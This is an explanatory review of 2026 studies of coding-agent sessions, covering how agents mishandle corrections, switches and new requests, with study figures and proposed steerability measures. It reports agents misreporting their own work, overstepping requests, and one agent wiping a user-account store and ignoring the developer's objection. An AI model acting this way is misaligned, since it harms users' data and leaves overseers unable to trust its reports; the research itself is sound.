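In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories to look more closely at what had gone wrong. Of the sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat's first release. Most of the rest were chats that users of agents inside code editors had exported with a tool called SpecStory.

The researchers define misalignment as a breakdown that the developer visibly corrected or objected to. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed episodes of misalignment, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them because the quotations did not support the claim, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 93% of a random sample to be genuine.

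The table gives the share of episodes in each category, and an episode can belong to more than one. The last column is this reference's interpretation and is not part of the study.

| Category | Share | How a misread message might appear there |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a developer's constraint | 38.3% | An ignored update, if the constraint arrived during the task |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 27.0% | A false switch or a false merge, among many other misreadings |
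| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | The agent says it has applied a correction that it ignored |
| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | No direct match |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | No direct match |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | The agent treats a side question as a request for changes |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% | No direct match |

GPT-5.4 also labeled the causes of these episodes. The most common was failure to follow a clear instruction (36.5%), and in 26.9% of episodes it could not determine the cause. The other causes were an ambiguous or incomplete request (15.4%), acting before gathering enough information (11.1%), expanding the scope (9.5%), losing earlier context (4.3%), and following a default over the developer's stated preference (2.4%). These labels are less reliable than the categories above. GPT-5.4 matched the experts'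 agreed causes in 72% of a sample, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%.

Tang and colleagues found far fewer breakdowns than the SWE-chat pushback rate suggests. They counted about one episode per twenty turns in sessions with terminal agents. Roughly two-thirds of those sessions came from SWE-chat, where users pushed back in 41% of turns in the first release. The figures differ partly because one episode can include several complaints and the second pass was strict. But Baumann and colleagues also count changes of mind as pushback, even when the agent made no mistake, so their rate is a poor estimate of how often agents go wrong.

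### Costs and resolutions

Most episodes (90.5%) only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage to code or other parts of the system, and eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to undo. The boundary between wasted effort and reversible damage is uncertain, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity labels only 64% of the time.

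Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution. The outcome of the rest is unknown because developers usually report a failure but often move on without confirming a fix. In 91.5% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after pushback. In 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself.

Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that safety depends on developers watching closely. That may be true, but their method almost guarantees a high figure, because an episode enters the data only if the developer objected. If an agent began to drop the refactoring, noticed the five unconverted pages and finished them before the developer said anything, the data would not include it. The 3.0% therefore doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes.

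### Looking for the three mistakes

Tang and colleagues have no separate category for false switches, false merges or ignored updates. The closest match to an ignored update is a constraint violation caused by lost context, for example when an agent returns to an earlier design style or deletes something the developer asked it to keep. Lost context appeared in about 690 episodes, roughly one for every thirty sessions. Some of these may not be ignored updates, because the forgotten instruction could have been in the opening request. Many real ignored updates are probably in the much larger group of plain failures to follow an instruction.

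In one of the eleven most damaging episodes, a developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the site's store of user accounts. The developer complained that this had destroyed user data, but the agent ignored the correction, and its next changes would have deleted the store again.

False switches are harder to find because they leave work undone, and a chat log is weak evidence that something did not happen. In the second pass, GPT-5.4 rejected about 4,900 proposed episodes in which the agent had supposedly not carried out a request, because the log might have omitted the relevant tool calls. It rejected about 1,800 more because the session ended before the agent could finish. These exclusions protect the study's accuracy, but they probably also remove some cases in which an agent did abandon its task.

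The closest case to a false merge is when an agent treats a question as an instruction. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slide's proportions, but the developer had wanted landscape for the whole presentation. In the running example, the agent would respond to "which file holds the config?" by editing the config. A false merge that is discovered only in a later code review may not appear in the chat.

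Constraint violations deserve the most attention in agents that work alone for long periods. They made up 49% of misalignment episodes with terminal agents and 32% in code editors. Misalignment per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations became a larger share of what remained. These violations may also be more visible than other failures, since a developer is likely to repeat a broken rule in the chat but might fix a small bug without mentioning it.

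### Telling a correction from the next step

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, needed to know why users had written each message, because they replay recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user. Their scheme for pushback has five labels:

- Corrected: the user says the agent got something wrong and wants it fixed.
- Rejected: the user refuses or reverts what the agent did or proposed.
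- Interrupted: the user stopped the agent before its turn ended.
- Redirected: because of what the agent did, the user changes the approach or what the agent should work on.
- None: the user accepts the work and gives the next step, answers a question, asks for information, or adds something the agent could not have known.

The label "redirected" applies only if the agent's behavior prompted the change, which the SWE-chat labels don't require. The next table shows how the five messages in the running example would probably be labeled under each scheme if they arrived after the agent's turn.

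| Message | SWE-chat | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|
| "use JWT tokens instead" | Correction | Redirected if the agent's work prompted it, otherwise none |
| "also fix the tests" | No pushback | None |
| "leave the login page alone after all" | Correction | Rejected if the user objects to the edits, otherwise redirected or none |
| "which file holds the config?" | No pushback | None |
| "write the release notes" | No pushback | None |

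Both schemes put an addition and a new task under the same label. "Redirected" also covers a new design for the refactoring and a switch to different work. "Interrupted" fits any of the five messages if the user stops the agent to send it, so that label shows when the message was sent but not what it meant.

Kim and colleagues don't report how reliably people or models apply these labels. GPT-5.6 Luna used the scheme only to choose where replays should begin in a study with 16 participants. The paper does report a kappa of 0.652 between a person and a model (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but that is for errors by the simulated user. The best available guide to the labels' reliability is the similar SWE-chat scheme, which people applied fairly consistently but the chosen model did not.

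Another part of the method comes closer to separating an update from a new task. To build the simulated user, Claude agents read the whole session and divide it into intents, meaning outcomes the user wanted. If the user replaces a request because of new information, the agents record the old and new requests as separate intents, and the old one can lapse. If the user only refines the same outcome, they record one intent with the final requirements.

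Under this rule, "use JWT tokens instead" is a refinement if the user prefers tokens, but a replacement if the agent has just reported that the server can't store sessions. The distinction helps a simulator decide whether a different agent would receive the request. It is less useful to a working agent, which should keep the password checks it has gathered in both cases. It also relies on hindsight, since the Claude agents can see how the session ended.

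Of the 491 intents in the 89 sessions, more than half had a condition for when the user would raise them, most often that another intent was already satisfied. Only six had a condition for when the user would drop them. Users in these sessions therefore usually asked for the next thing after the last one was done, and rarely abandoned a request because of what they learned. That pattern would favor queueing over steering, but the sample is small and includes only sessions in which the user had pushed back at least once.

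Kim and colleagues then replayed 58 of the sessions with five models. In 23 of them, the user would make a request only in certain situations, for example if a review suggested another change.

| Model | Goals met, sessions without such requests | Goals met, sessions with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.6% | 55.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.5% | 43.4% |
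| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 51.1% |

Every model did worse on the sessions with situational requests, and the two GPT models' scores dropped the most. Those sessions may simply have been harder, and each model attempted each one only once. A false switch, where the agent drops earlier work to handle the new request, could lower these scores because the agent would miss goals. Mixing two pieces of work would usually not lower them, because the judge checks only whether each goal is met.

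### Sessions missing from the data

The SWE-chat and SpecStory logs come from developers who chose to publish their work. They include few company projects, and a single project can strongly affect the results. For example, about 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and one of the two topics with the highest pushback rate, 74%, consists mostly of messages from that repository.

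SWE-chat also misses some of the worst sessions. If a user abandons all of the agent's work, perhaps because the agent wiped out an afternoon's refactoring, there is no commit and therefore no published log.

*UserSWE* (2026) draws on private records of 20,859 sessions with a company's internal coding assistant, 13,530 of which changed code. A model labeled users' messages by how they described a problem and its cause. After the opening message, users most often described a clear symptom and gave either no cause or the correct one. The researchers read ten sessions per category and agreed with the model's labels every time. The published labels don't show whether a message belonged to the current task.

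Researchers also lose the timing of messages when they turn sessions into tests. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions, uses a simulated user who cannot interrupt the agent during a turn. Agents that performed better needed far fewer corrections, which supports using the number of corrections as a sign of quality. But every correction arrives after the agent has stopped, so it cannot disrupt work in progress. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user also waits for each turn to end.

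### What users want from steering

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, including eight software engineers, for about 40 minutes each in *From Watching to Steering*. Most reviewed the agent's work after it had finished, while others watched the steps of risky or ambiguous tasks as they happened. This fits the SWE-chat finding that users push back after a turn far more often than they interrupt.

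The participants found the available ways of correcting an agent too crude. If they let it continue, an early mistake could spread through later work, but if they restarted it, they lost work they had already checked. They wanted to step in at a particular point and keep everything that was still good.

Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which shows the agent's steps as a diagram and lets the user branch off from an earlier one. A user who now wants JWT tokens could return to the point where the agent had gathered the password checks but not yet written the session store. The user decides what to keep, which avoids a false switch that discards the checks. Branching takes more effort than typing a sentence, and the user has to know which step to return to. VibeTrace also turns past corrections into reusable instructions, which raised the share of benchmark tasks solved from 65% to 68%, though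 that gain doesn't measure how well branching works.

Kim and colleagues' participants compared agents by reading replays of their own sessions. Afterward, 14 of the 16 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted. Eight mentioned differences in how the agents worked with the user. One of them liked an agent for listening and was put off by another that pushed its own suggestions. Four planned to change how they steer agents, for instance by giving context earlier. Each participant read three short replays, so their reactions are better evidence of what users value than of which agent handles corrections best.

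Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research has neglected these questions because it concentrates on what agents can do alone. They define steerability as an agent's ability to respond to human control during a task and to offer useful points where people can exercise it. In their view, researchers have mostly described how developers behave or designed ways for people and agents to plan together, without explaining how an agent should organize its work so that users keep control. Benchmarks such as InterruptBench and DynaRev now measure part of steerability for agents that use websites, but a large research gap remains for coding agents.

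They also propose a measure:

S = average of sim(τ′, τ*)

Here τ′ is the sequence of actions the agent takes after the user intervenes, τ* is the sequence the user's message should have led to, and sim measures their similarity. The average is taken over many interventions at control points, such as a choice between two designs or a request for confirmation. The many interruptions at the end of Claude Code's planning stage suggest that users do use such points, but a mid-task message can arrive at any moment.

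A single similarity score also wouldn't show which mistake the agent made. Suppose five pages are left to convert when the user writes "also fix the tests", and five test files need repair. The ideal sequence then has ten steps. An agent that abandons the pages and repairs the tests completes five steps, as does an agent that finishes the pages and never starts on the tests. If sim is the share of ideal steps completed, both score 0.5, although the first made a false switch and the second ignored an update. An agent that completes all ten steps and then puts unrelated release notes in the same commit would score 1.0 unless the measure also penalized extra actions.
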